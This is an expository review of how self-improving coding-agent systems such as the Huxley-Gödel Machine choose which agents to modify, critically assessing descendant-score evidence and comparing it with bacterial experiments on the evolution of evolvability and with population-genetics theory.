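CMP depends on the best agent that a clade will produce, while the descendant score is an average over all the clade's tests, so the two can rank clades in opposite orders. For example, suppose two clades have three agents each, and every agent takes ten tests. If the agents in the first clade pass 9, 1 and 1 tests, and those in the second pass 5 each, the first clade scores 37% and the second 50%, even though the first contains the best agent.

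Wang and colleagues reply that the search tests agents with good results more often, so those agents count for more in the average. This moves the score towards what they call a soft maximum. Suppose the agent with 9 passes in the example takes 40 more tests and still passes 90% of them. Its clade's record becomes 47 of 70, or 67%, and the clade now ranks first.

The reply works when the search finds the strong agent early and tests it often. Frequent testing also gives an agent's own score more weight in its rating as a parent. If A took 40 more tests and kept passing 60% of them, its descendant score would rise from 40% to 51%, even though its children had not improved. The definition of CMP allows for some of this, since A is a member of its own clade. But the average can settle anywhere between the clade's best and worst agents, depending on how the search divides its tests among them.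 *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* includes a proof that the estimate of an agent's own success rate approaches the true rate as tests accumulate, provided they are evenly balanced across tasks. That result does not extend to CMP.

The descendant score uses only the results of agents that already exist, whereas an oracle would also account for agents that don't exist yet. Suppose an agent reorganises its tools in a way that improves its descendants' results three generations later. The oracle would rate it highly at once. The search would have only the agent's mediocre results, and perhaps those of one mediocre child, and might never expand it again. CMP should protect this kind of agent, but the descendant score will reflect its value only if the search happens to keep expanding its line for long enough. Darzi and colleagues try to add some foresight by scoring the text of each proposed edit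 before any testing. In their experiments, this did as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents, or slightly better.

CMP also depends on the search policy, which is why π appears in its definition. The agent with reorganised tools has a high CMP under a patient policy and a low one under a policy that abandons a line after one poor child. An agent therefore has no fixed potential. This also makes the past record harder to interpret, since a clade may have done badly only because the search expanded the wrong members. The proof that the Gödel machine is optimal depends on the machine also choosing optimally at every later step, which isn't guaranteed in the working search.

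The proof is also limited to a machine that chooses between the latest parent and the latest child and can never go back. An archive search can go back, and it may return an agent from outside the clade it has just expanded. GMP is still a Q-value in that setting, but CMP is not always one. Wang and colleagues write that they can adapt the result to the larger setting, but the policies they carry over still choose between only two agents and ignore the rest of the tree.

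Exact CMP could be misleading in a full archive. The first agent's clade is the whole archive, so its CMP equals its GMP. Suppose the best final agent will probably come from the line of some later agent, M. Expanding the first agent again would waste one modification, but its CMP would stay close to M's because M's line is also part of the first agent's clade. If other lines had some chance of producing the best final agent, the first agent could rank above M. The pooled average reduces this problem because the first agent's score includes the failures of every weak agent in the archive.

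Lai and colleagues raise a different objection, that the score gives distant descendants as much weight as close ones. After many edits, an agent's success may be due more to its latest changes than to its ancestor's code. Lai and colleagues therefore multiply each descendant's results by λ^d, where d is the number of generations between ancestor and descendant and λ is at most 1. With λ = 0.5, a child's results count half as much as the agent's own, and a grandchild's count a quarter as much. B's score then falls from 57% to 53%, and A's rises from 40% to 45%. If λ falls below about 0.29, A overtakes B, because the agents' own results dominate.

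CMP doesn't discount distant descendants, because an early change that made later progress possible should get credit for it, however many generations that took. But discounting can help when the score is used to predict what an agent's next child will be like. When the search expands an old agent again, the new child starts from that agent's code, without the improvements made by the agent's existing descendants, so close descendants are better evidence.

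The theorem's assumptions about resources are also far from practice. It assumes that every agent's quality is already known and that only modifications use resources. In an 800-test run, the search makes only about 55 agents and has to estimate the quality of each from a handful of noisy results. Wang and colleagues therefore present their system as an approximation of the Gödel machine and support it with measurements from completed runs, in which descendant scores tracked later improvement more closely than agents' own scores did.

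## How well descendant scores predict improvement

Wang and colleagues measured how closely the descendant score tracked later improvement in finished runs, and compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agents with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. The Huxley-Gödel Machine did best in both tests. But the correlations come from different sets of agents, and its final agents beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's by only two tasks on each benchmark.

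### Measuring improvement after the run

After each run, Wang and colleagues took the best score that any of an agent's descendants had reached and used it as the target for the predictors. They excluded the agent itself so that its own score would not help predict itself. The theoretical CMP does include the agent, so this target measures the agent's value as an ancestor rather than CMP itself.

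For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, the predictor was the agent's own score, since both systems choose parents mainly by that score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it was the descendant score without the agent's own tests or the whole branch that led to the best descendant. Wang and colleagues removed these to limit leakage, because the full score includes the best descendant's tests, which are part of the outcome being predicted.

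Suppose agent X has passed 3 of 10 tests, and its children Y, Z and V have passed 4, 6 and 5 of 10. Y also has a child that passed 8 of 10. The target for X is 80%, the best score among its descendants. X's own score is 30%. Its full descendant score, which counts X itself, is 26 of 50, or 52%, but that includes the 8 passes that set the target. Excluding X itself and Y's branch leaves Z and V, which passed 11 of 20, or 55%. With these exclusions, the correlation depends on whether an agent's other branches do well when its best branch does well.

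This precaution probably makes the test harder than the real task in one way, because a working search can also use the best branch. But the test is easier in another way, because it uses records from the end of the run, when all the descendants exist, whereas a search has to choose parents when an agent has few or no descendants.

### The correlations

A correlation of 1 means the predictor and target rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more tests.

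| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Descendant score, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

On the weighted SWE-bench figures, the descendant score accounts for about 60% of the variation in the target (the square of 0.778), while agents' own scores account for 20% in SICA and 8% in the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the unweighted figures the lead is much smaller, at 26% for the descendant score against 20% for SICA's own scores. On Polyglot, by contrast, the descendant score does better without weights.

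Weighting makes sense in principle because a prediction from 100 tests is more reliable than one from five. But the oldest agents tend to have the largest clades, and these overlap because a parent's clade contains those of all its children. A few closely related agents could therefore account for much of a weighted correlation. Large swings in both directions also suggest that the figures are based on few agents. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of agents or margins of error.

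A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues measured each predictor on a different run, using the tree that its own system had grown. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use the agent's own score as the predictor, so their unweighted correlations differ only because they were measured on different sets of agents.

The trees differ in which agents can be measured. SICA builds only on its top scorer, so its weaker agents have no descendants to measure. This narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation. Its SWE-bench run also broke down after 360 tests, enough for about six agents at 60 tests each, and a correlation of 0.444 across so few agents is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's tree, the formula gives no prediction for an agent with a single child, because removing that child's branch leaves no tests. A fairer comparison would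 have compared agents' own scores with their descendants' scores for the same agents in one tree.

The target also has a weakness, because it is the highest measured score among the descendants, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose every agent can solve exactly half the tasks and takes 15 tests. The best descendant score will average about 57% for an agent with two descendants and about 70% for an agent with ten. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more children to clades with high pass rates, so the best scores in those clades would tend to be higher even if their members were no better. This could create some correlation between the descendant score and the target.

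The top score can be noisy. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports a later rerun of the Huxley-Gödel Machine in which the agent with the highest raw score had taken only five tests and passed them all. If that agent's score were used as the target for its ancestors, each of them would get 100%.

### Two more tasks out of sixty

In the comparison of final agents, all three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the scaffolds and GPT-5 mini took the tests. On Polyglot, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder did the editing and a small version took the tests. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks.

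| System | SWE-bench, tasks solved of 60 | CPU-hours | Polyglot, tasks solved of 59 | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 24 (40.0%) | – | 12 (20.3%) | – |
| SICA | 30 (50.0%) | run broke down | 15 (25.4%) | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 (53.3%) | 1,231 | 16 (27.1%) | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 (56.7%) | 517 | 18 (30.5%) | 347 |

A gap of two tasks out of 60, or 3.3 percentage points, can arise by chance between runs of the same agent. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different group, ran each of 20 agents eight times on the same set of 89 or 97 tasks. The standard deviation of an agent's score across runs ranged from 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points, and scores on smaller sets vary more.

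Repeating the whole search would add further variation, because a different early edit can change the edits that follow. Wang and colleagues report one search per system on each benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both, which is mildly encouraging, but if the three systems were equally good, it would still do so by chance one time in nine.

The final scores also come from the tasks that guided the search, so they may be somewhat high for all three systems.

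### Faster running, and the missing comparison

The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 42% as many CPU-hours as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and 15% as many on Polyglot. Both systems ran 800 tests, so the difference came from the hours used per test, about 0.6 compared with 1.5 on SWE-bench. Choosing better parents would not in itself make tests faster. Wang and colleagues expected the reduction to come from running edits and tests in parallel.

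Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, measured this effect in SIFT, a later system that also does edits and tests in parallel. On average over five runs, this parallelism accounted for most of the speedup. Letting agents become parents before their tests had finished added a smaller gain.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain in accuracy over the Darwin Gödel Machine may not come from its rule for choosing parents. The two systems also differ in when they create agents, how they divide tests among them and how they pick the final agent. With the same 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine can create about four times as many agents, which gives it more chances of producing a good one however it chooses parents.

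An ablation, a rerun with one part changed or removed, could separate these effects. The system would draw parents using each agent's own passes and failures instead of its clade's, with everything else unchanged. Wang and colleagues report no such run.

### The 500-task run and transfer

The largest Huxley-Gödel Machine run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, enough for about 220 agents. It started from an agent whose only tool was the command line. With GPT-5 mini used for the tests, the score rose from 53.2% (266 tasks) to 61.4% (307 tasks).

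A gain of 41 tasks is hard to explain by luck, so it is good evidence that the system as a whole can improve an agent. It doesn't show whether the choice of parents helped, because no other system ran at the same scale. A net gain also doesn't mean that the agent kept all its old abilities. In *Beneath the Surface*, each of the 16 evolved agents could solve some tasks that its starting agent had failed in all eight attempts, but could no longer solve some that its starting agent had solved at least once.

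Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, 93 of which are also in SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 83 of the other 207 tasks (40.1%), compared with 72 (34.8%) for the starting agent, so at least part of the improvement carried over.

SWE-agent, a coding agent designed by people, solved 39.6% of the same tasks with the same model, or one task fewer. With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 48.8%, one task more than the best entry that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet (48.3%). Wang and colleagues describe their agent as human-level on this basis, but the GPT-5 comparison is between agents running on different models. Wang and colleagues also don't give the starting agent's score with GPT-5, so it is unclear how much the evolved scaffold contributed.

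The agent also solved 27.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench-Live Lite with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. These tasks are more recent, so models are less likely to have memorised them.

### Later systems and their rules for choosing parents

Three other systems from 2026 have strong reported results, but none of these results isolate the effect of the descendant score. The Mendel Gödel Machine uses the score but also changes how agents edit themselves. SIFT and Group-Evolving Agents choose parents in other ways.

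| System | How it chooses parents | Search budget | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Descendant score | 200 tests, 24 edits | Reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine |
| SIFT | An AI judge's ranking, own score and times already chosen | Up to 30 edits | Apparently copied the Huxley-Gödel Machine's published score |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Own score and novelty | 30 rounds with two children each | Ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine |

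#### Mendel Gödel Machine

*Mendel Gödel Machine*, from August 2026, offers the closest comparison because its system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine had the same starting agent, budget and model, the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent edits itself after seeing the log of one failed task. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent may instead compare its logs from two tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with an attempt by an agent from another lineage.

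On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 41 of 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 44, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's solved 47. On Polyglot, they solved 30, 46 and 55 of 59 tasks, respectively. The paper's tables give the Mendel Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score as 78.3%, but a passage in its appendix gives 61.7% for the same run.

The large gap on Polyglot is evidence that better-informed edits help, but it doesn't test whether descendant scores are a good guide, because both systems use them to draw agents. The Mendel Gödel Machine also sometimes overrides the draw. When it compares two lineages and only one of the two agents solved the task, it edits the one that failed, even if the draw picked the other. Its settings give these comparisons a weight of 45% among the three kinds of edit.

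The ablations are also hard to interpret. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes no comparisons between lineages or between tasks, and its final agent solved 46 Polyglot tasks. With only comparisons between tasks, the final agent solved 44, and with only comparisons between lineages, it solved 47. If both comparisons help, both partial versions should have solved more than 46, but the first did not. According to the paper, the cost of the experiments limited the number of repeated runs.

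With 200 tests and 24 edits, each agent takes about eight tests on average, so descendant scores are rough, especially for agents with few descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final Polyglot agent had taken only 14 tests when the search chose it. Its scaffold brought little benefit on other benchmarks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 8 of 60 tasks, while the starting agent solved 10. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it solved 26 of 60, while the starting agent solved 25. The Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold solved 16 on Pro and 33 on Multilingual.

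The Huxley-Gödel Machine's improvements transferred better between models. The scaffold from its SWE-bench run raised the score of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 45.0% to 70.0% on the same 60 tasks.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* also includes a simulation of the Darwin, Huxley and Mendel systems. The simulated agents differ in how many of 100 components they have right, but a standard edit has the same 25% chance of fixing a fault whichever agent makes it. The simulation therefore leaves out differences in editing ability, which CMP should reward.

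#### SIFT

SIFT, from September 2026, uses an AI judge to choose parents before slow test results arrive. The judge reads the complete code of two agents and picks the one it expects to do better. SIFT turns these verdicts into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

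exp(−α × judge rank − β × score rank) / (1 + v)^η,

where rank 1 is the best, v is the number of times the agent has already been a parent, and α, β and η set the weight of each part. With η = 1, the lower half of the formula works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's novelty bonus. An untested agent temporarily gets its parent's score. Descendants' results play no part.

Fu and colleagues list SIFT at 31.1% on Polyglot and the Huxley-Gödel Machine at 30.5%, both evaluated with the small Qwen3-Coder model. SIFT solved 70 of 225 tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score matches its published result on 59 tasks, so they apparently did not rerun it. The 0.6-point difference means little because the scores come from different sets of tasks.

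The comparison of SIFT with and without its judge is more useful. With OpenAI's o3-mini taking the tests, SIFT reached 29.8% without a judge and 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as judge. Three further runs with o3-mini scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. This suggests that reading an agent's code can reveal something that a small set of test results doesn't.

Results on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, support the same conclusion. During the search, the top-scoring agent solved 19 of the 50 tasks used, and the agent the judge rated highest solved 18. Fu and colleagues then ran both three times on the full benchmark. The top scorer averaged 25.0 tasks, slightly fewer than the starting agent's 26.0, while the judge's choice averaged 32.7. The judge had detected that the top scorer's main new feature, a tool for checking its own answers, was off by default.

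In that run, the judge's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the agents' own scores on the full benchmark, rather than their descendants' scores. Fu and colleagues describe one mid-scoring agent that the judge ranked first and whose child reached the top score, but one chosen case is weak evidence of how often that happens.

#### Group-Evolving Agents

*Group-Evolving Agents* multiplies each agent's own score by the square root of its novelty, and selects the two agents with the highest products as parents. Novelty is high when an agent solves different tasks from the four agents most similar to it. For example, an agent with a score of 60% and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. An agent with a score of 50% and a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so it ranks higher.

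The two parents share their logs and past edits, and each produces a child. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the coding for the first 20 rounds on SWE-bench and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 10, while o1 diagnosed failures throughout. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents with a matching schedule of models solved 56.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine was not part of this comparison, and its identical score of 56.7% comes from a separate 60-task experiment.

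The 14-point gap could come from shared experience, the novelty rule or both. Either way, the system did well while relying mainly on agents' own scores. The paper justifies that choice with the same argument as the Darwin Gödel Machine, that editing an agent is a coding task.

### What the evidence supports about prediction

Some independent evidence supports the claim that an agent's own score is a weak guide to later improvement. *Beneath the Surface* studied four pools of four existing agents, which produced 48 children in total under a common procedure. The highest-scoring parent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the pools.

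This result does not show that high scorers make bad parents. If scores had no bearing on improvement, the top scorer would still miss first place in all four pools about 32% of the time. If improvement is measured as the gain over the parent's own score, high scorers also have less room to improve, and a parent's lucky score makes its children look worse by comparison. The experiment also does not show whether descendant scores would have picked better parents.

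The evidence that descendant scores predict improvement is a set of correlations from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's own runs. They suggest that when some of an agent's branches do well, its best branch tends to do well too. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some agents have potential for improvement that their own scores don't show.

Descendant scores may predict better simply because they pool more tests of similar code, not because they detect hidden potential. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so testing an agent's descendants also indirectly tests the agent. Wang and colleagues list the larger sample as an advantage of the method. If the larger sample is the whole explanation, testing each agent more thoroughly would work about as well as testing its descendants.

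The two explanations predict different results for agents whose own scores are equal and based on many tests. If hidden potential matters, the agents with better descendant scores should still produce better new children. An experiment could check this by having each of these agents make several children under the same procedure and testing them on tasks the search never used. None of these studies included such an experiment.

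## Bacteria selected for the ability to evolve

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection can favour the capacity to improve, and bacteria are convenient for testing this. They reproduce quickly and survive freezing, so researchers can return to an ancestor and let it evolve again. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (*Experimental evolution of evolvability*, 2025) tested lineage selection directly by requiring lines of bacteria to change form repeatedly and replacing those that failed with copies of those that succeeded.

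### How the lineages competed

The experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can take two forms in an unshaken vial of liquid. Cells of the smooth form soon use up the oxygen in the liquid. A mutant that makes cellulose then has an advantage, because the cellulose glues its descendants together in a mat at the surface, where there is air. Once the mat exists, a mutant that stops making cellulose spreads, because it can live in the mat without using energy to build it.

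Barnett and colleagues started each lineage from a single mat-forming colony, a patch of cells descended from one cell. After six days they spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for smooth colonies. If they found any, they used one to start a fresh vial, and three days later they looked for mat-formers. Because each round began with one colony, a lineage could not carry over cells of the other form and had to produce each change by a new mutation.

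The experiment had four populations of eight lineages each. A lineage that failed to produce the required form died out, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage from the same population took its place. Without these replacements, all four populations would have died out early. Selection within a vial favoured cells that grew well at the time, while selection between vials favoured lineages that could still make the next switch.

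Lineages that passed the same round could have very different chances of passing the next. Barnett (2022), in *How bias in the production of phenotypic variation shapes and is shaped*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiment, gives figures for one of the populations. Lineages that had become smooth by damaging the genes for the cellulose-making machinery failed the next switch, when they needed that machinery again, in 38 of 53 cases (72%). Lineages that had become smooth in other ways failed in only 18 of 229 cases (8%). All of them had passed the previous round, so they would have received equal scores if judged on that round alone.

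### The same rule, different outcomes

| Population | Outcome | Mutation rate compared with the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| A | A lineage with a broken DNA-repair gene, *mutS*, took over | About 300 times higher across the genome |
| B | A lineage with one mutation-prone site took over | Up to about 10,000 times higher at that site, with no general rise |
| C | A lineage with a broken DNA-repair gene, *uvrD*, took over | About 350 times higher across the genome |
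| D | All eight lineages failed at transition 48 | – |

A cell that repairs fewer copying errors produces more mutants of every kind, including the kind it needs for the next switch. In population A, the error rate had risen across the whole genome, but the useful errors were in one gene that affects cellulose production. This gene contains a long run of the DNA letter G, and cells without a working *mutS* often add or drop a letter in such runs. Barnett found that errors in this run were switching the mat on and off.

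Breaking a repair gene seems to be a common solution. A lineage in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory also lost *mutS*. In a later one, reported in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025), a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, appeared early among lineages that started without a genetic switch.

The narrower solution evolved only in population B, so the experiment cannot show how often to expect it. It also cannot show whether the solution arose by chance or because of B's starting point, since each population had a different founder. The founders came from the earlier experiment, where they had already been through 21 switches, and they carried an average of nine mutations of their own.

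Barnett traced the mass extinction in population D to a lineage whose smooth cells could partly form mats. Mat-forming mutants therefore had less of an advantage and stopped appearing reliably. By then this lineage had taken over all eight vials, and all eight failed together. They failed again in two reruns. Replacement favors lineages that succeeded in the past, so it can spread one with a hidden flaw and remove the alternatives. In population D, no two lines of descent coexisted for more than 11 transitions.

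The rule required lineages to keep switching but did not specify how, so it rewarded a precise genetic switch in one population and the loss of error correction in two others. *The variability of evolvability* (2025), a study of simulated organisms, likewise found that the selection regime alone did not predict whether or how evolvability would evolve.

### How the mutation-prone site works

Population B went through 80 transitions, or about 360 days of growth, in which Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes. One gene, *pflu0185*, gradually became the main target and accounted for 306 of the 520 successful switches. In 186 of those 306, the mutation added or removed copies of the same seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC.

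The gene's protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production. The cells are smooth while the gene works, but when it breaks, the signal builds up and they form a mat. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so seven extra letters change how all the later letters are grouped and ruin the protein. Removing the seven letters repairs the gene, and so does adding two more copies of them, because 21 extra letters make seven groups of three.

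Repeated sequences are easy to miscopy. The two strands of DNA can come apart and rejoin one repeat out of line, so that the new copy gains or loses a repeat. The more repeats there are, the more often this happens. Barnett and colleagues measured how often such errors occurred in *pflu0185* at three stages:

| Stage | Error rate compared with the ancestor |
|---|---|
| Just before the final lineages split, no extra copy | 3 times higher |
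| One extra copy | About 450 times higher |
| Five extra copies, the most seen in the main experiment | More than 10,000 times higher |

The threefold rise came before any repeat was added and was an unplanned result of earlier mutations. By then, *pflu0185* and the DNA just in front of it had collected 24 mutations, each of which had caused a switch. Some damaged the protein and turned the mat on. Others made the cell read the gene more often, which compensated for the weakened protein and turned the mat off again. By the end of this series, the cell was reading the gene 30 times as much as the ancestor did, and heavily read DNA is more prone to copying errors.

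Every one of these mutations spread because of its immediate benefit, not because evolution could anticipate the future. In *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), the Max Planck Society's announcement of its study, Rainey describes how evolution can gain what "appears to be 'foresight'". A common objection to selection for evolvability is that traits with only a future benefit will disappear before they become useful. That objection doesn't apply here, because the bacteria never had to give up a present advantage for a future one.

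Switching through the repeat was associated with a fall in extinctions from 26% of lineages per transition to 10%, or from about two of the eight lineages to fewer than one. This association could have other causes, since the late lineages differed from the early ones in many ways. But lineages that inherited the first duplication also had about five times the odds of surviving the next switch, compared with lineages that inherited any other mutation, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.8 to 12.9).

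Extinctions continued partly because every lineage that lengthened its repeat later went back to a single copy. A very high error rate was unnecessary because the vials held so many cells and the rounds lasted so long.

### When the environment changed faster

Barnett and colleagues then made the task harder. They started 32 lineages from a mat-forming cell with one extra copy of the repeat, reduced the population size 30-fold, and allowed 24 hours per switch instead of three or six days.

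Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy. This restored the slow-mutating sequence, and they all died out at the next switch. The survivors descended from lineages that had made the first switch by adding copies. After ten switches, they had an average of eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16. The site therefore adapted quickly to a faster cycle.

This second experiment is stronger evidence for the value of the repeat than the fall in extinctions, because all 32 lineages began with the same genome. It also shows that a single result can reveal little about a lineage's ability to evolve. Losing a copy and adding copies both produced smooth cells on the first day, but only adding copies left a lineage able to switch back the next day.

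The site also seems to have helped lineages adapt more generally. In the six-day phase of the main experiment, 19 of 91 switches made through the repeat (21%) came with a second mutation, compared with 10 of 167 other switches (6%). Barnett and colleagues suggest that lineages that switch early have time left to adapt in other ways. Two of these extra mutations together raised the fitness of the mat form by about 40%, but several others had little effect or helped one form but harmed the other.

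### What a high mutation rate costs

Barnett and colleagues did not measure how much the raised mutation rates harmed populations A and C, but they point to Muller's ratchet, the build-up of harmful mutations in asexual organisms, which cannot easily shed them. A single mutation-prone site avoids most of this danger because the rest of the genome mutates at the normal rate.

Experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* show the danger of high mutation rates. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018) reports the result in its title and notes that most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* reports that strains with high mutation rates got worse at living in environments other than the one they were evolving in, mainly because they accumulated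 mutations and not because they benefited from losing unused abilities. An ability can therefore decay simply because selection no longer acts on it.

High mutation rates can also be temporary. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, *E. coli* evolved high rates while adapting to rising levels of alcohol, but the rates fell quickly whenever the level stayed constant. The broken repair genes had not reverted, so other mutations had probably compensated for them.

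A high mutation rate also doesn't prove that selection has acted on whole lineages. One long-running experiment has followed 12 populations of *E. coli* for over 60,000 generations, with no rule for replacing failed lineages. Half of the populations still evolved high mutation rates, according to *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*. One possible reason is hitchhiking, in which a broken DNA repair gene spreads along with a useful mutation that it helped to cause. This can happen because bacteria that reproduce without sex pass on their whole genome together. In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, the evidence for selection between lineages comes from the repeated deaths and replacements, which the researchers could follow round by round.

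### Eventual winners that started behind

The same long-running experiment with *E. coli* provides a closer parallel to the choice between a high-scoring agent and one with better descendants. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived bacteria frozen at generation 500 of one population. They picked two eventual winners, clones with mutations that later spread through the whole population, and two eventual losers, clones from lines that later died out.

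All four clones were fitter than the original ancestor, by 13% to 23%. But the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have died out within about 350 more generations.

To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each clone and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted originally. By the end, descendants of the eventual winners were on average 2.1% fitter than those of the eventual losers. Not every winner's descendant beat every loser's, but the advantage appeared too consistently for one lucky mutation in the original population to explain it.

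The winners mutated at about the same rate as the losers. Eight sequenced descendants, four of each type, had gained 16 mutations on the winning side and 15 on the losing side. The winners did better partly because they could still benefit from a later change in a gene called *spoT*. The losers carried a version of another gene, *topA*, that helped them progress faster at first but removed most or all of the benefit of the *spoT* change. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 populations descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers.

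The winners' advantage took several mutations to appear. Woods and colleagues estimate that the winners were still about 4.5% behind after the first beneficial mutation had spread in each type. Selecting these clones by the fitness of their immediate descendants would therefore have favored the losers, just as selecting them by their own fitness would have. This supports counting later descendants, as clade-metaproductivity (CMP) does, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's descendant score may miss such late gains.

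The agent studies lack a test like these replays. Zhang and colleagues found that some ancestors of their best agent had scored low, but they did not rerun the search from those ancestors and their higher-scoring rivals to see which did better. Cost is one obstacle, since 40 full-length replays at the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 per run would cost $880,000. Shorter runs on a cheaper benchmark would cost far less.

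Woods and colleagues studied four clones from a single population, and chose them knowing which lines had won. Their result shows that low fitness can hide greater potential, but not how often it does. The evolutionary biologist Michael Desai, who was not involved in the study, raised the same question in Akst's *Evolvability, observed* (2011). According to the article, the large population also gave the weaker clones time to catch up. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (2025) reports a later contest between wild strains of yeast, in which initial fitness was mostly a good guide to the outcome. An agent's own score may likewise be a reasonable guide to how its descendants will perform in most cases, and badly wrong in a few.

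### Where the comparison with agents fails

Bacterial mutations arise without regard to what the cell needs, whereas an agent's edits come from a foundation model and are usually meant to fix a known fault. Even an agent's first edit has a target, while population B went through about 40 transitions before its mutations became concentrated where they were useful. An agent also cannot raise its mutation rate as a bacterium can, because the search sets how many children each agent gets, but its edits could become larger or riskier.

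Bacteria also inherit the machinery that copies and repairs their DNA, so selection can change how mutations arise. In most agent systems, much of the equivalent machinery is the foundation model, which stays frozen. Evolvability therefore has less room to evolve than in a bacterium, where every part of the process can mutate. Selection can still act on the scaffold, for example by favouring better editing tools or code that is easier to modify.

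Barnett and colleagues' rule was also a much purer test of the ability to change than the descendant score is. Each round required the opposite form, so a bacterial lineage could not pass by staying the same, whereas an agent can keep a good descendant score even if none of its edits has improved anything.

Unlike an archive search, population D could not go back to another line after reaching a dead end. But the bacteria had far more opportunities to evolve. Population B alone made 640 attempts at a switch, each in a vial that could hold about 10 billion cells. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's main runs produced about 55 agents each, which leaves much less variation for selection between lineages to act on.

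## Selecting for evolvability in theory and in software

The mutations that made Barnett and colleagues' bacteria more evolvable also helped them immediately. Natural selection has more trouble favoring a variant that does worse at first but would do better later, because fitter rivals may wipe it out before its advantage appears. Software can avoid this problem by creating offspring just to see how they perform, but this takes a lot of computation.

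### When a costly variant can win

Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, model a population of N asexual organisms. Beneficial mutations appear at a rate of U per organism per generation, and each raises fitness by s. They then introduce a variant whose later mutations raise fitness by a larger amount, s′. A variant with no effect has a 1 in N chance of taking over the population, so selection favours any variant whose chance, p, is higher.

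In a small population, beneficial mutations are rare and spread one at a time. A variant that lowers fitness by more than an ordinary beneficial mutation raises it will usually die out. In a large population, many beneficial mutations appear at about the same time, and their carriers compete because they cannot combine their mutations through sex. Since rival lines keep gaining mutations too, a line usually needs several more to win, and a variant whose later mutations are more beneficial gains on its rivals with each one.

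For a variant with no immediate cost and a moderate advantage later, the result is

ln(Np) ≈ [1 − (s/s′)²] × ln √(Ns × NU)

In a population of 100 million where ordinary beneficial mutations raise fitness by 1% and occur once per 100,000 organisms per generation, Ns is 1 million, NU is 1,000, and the square root of their product is about 31,600. If the variant's later mutations are 1.5 times as beneficial, the bracket equals 0.56 and Np is about 316. This means the variant is about 316 times as likely to take over as one that makes no difference. Its chance is still only about 3 in a million, because nearly all new variants die out while they are rare.

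An immediate cost, c, reduces this advantage. If the mutation rate stays the same, selection still favours the variant when

[1 − (s/s′)²] × ln √(Ns × NU) > (s/s′) × c × x/v,

where x is the fitness lead of the fittest organisms over the average and v is the rate at which average fitness rises. In the example, x/v is about 800 generations, so the variant breaks even at a cost of about 1%, as much as an ordinary beneficial mutation gains. More frequent mutations also help, but less. To match the benefit of mutations that are 1.5 times as good, the variant would need ordinary ones about four or five times as often.

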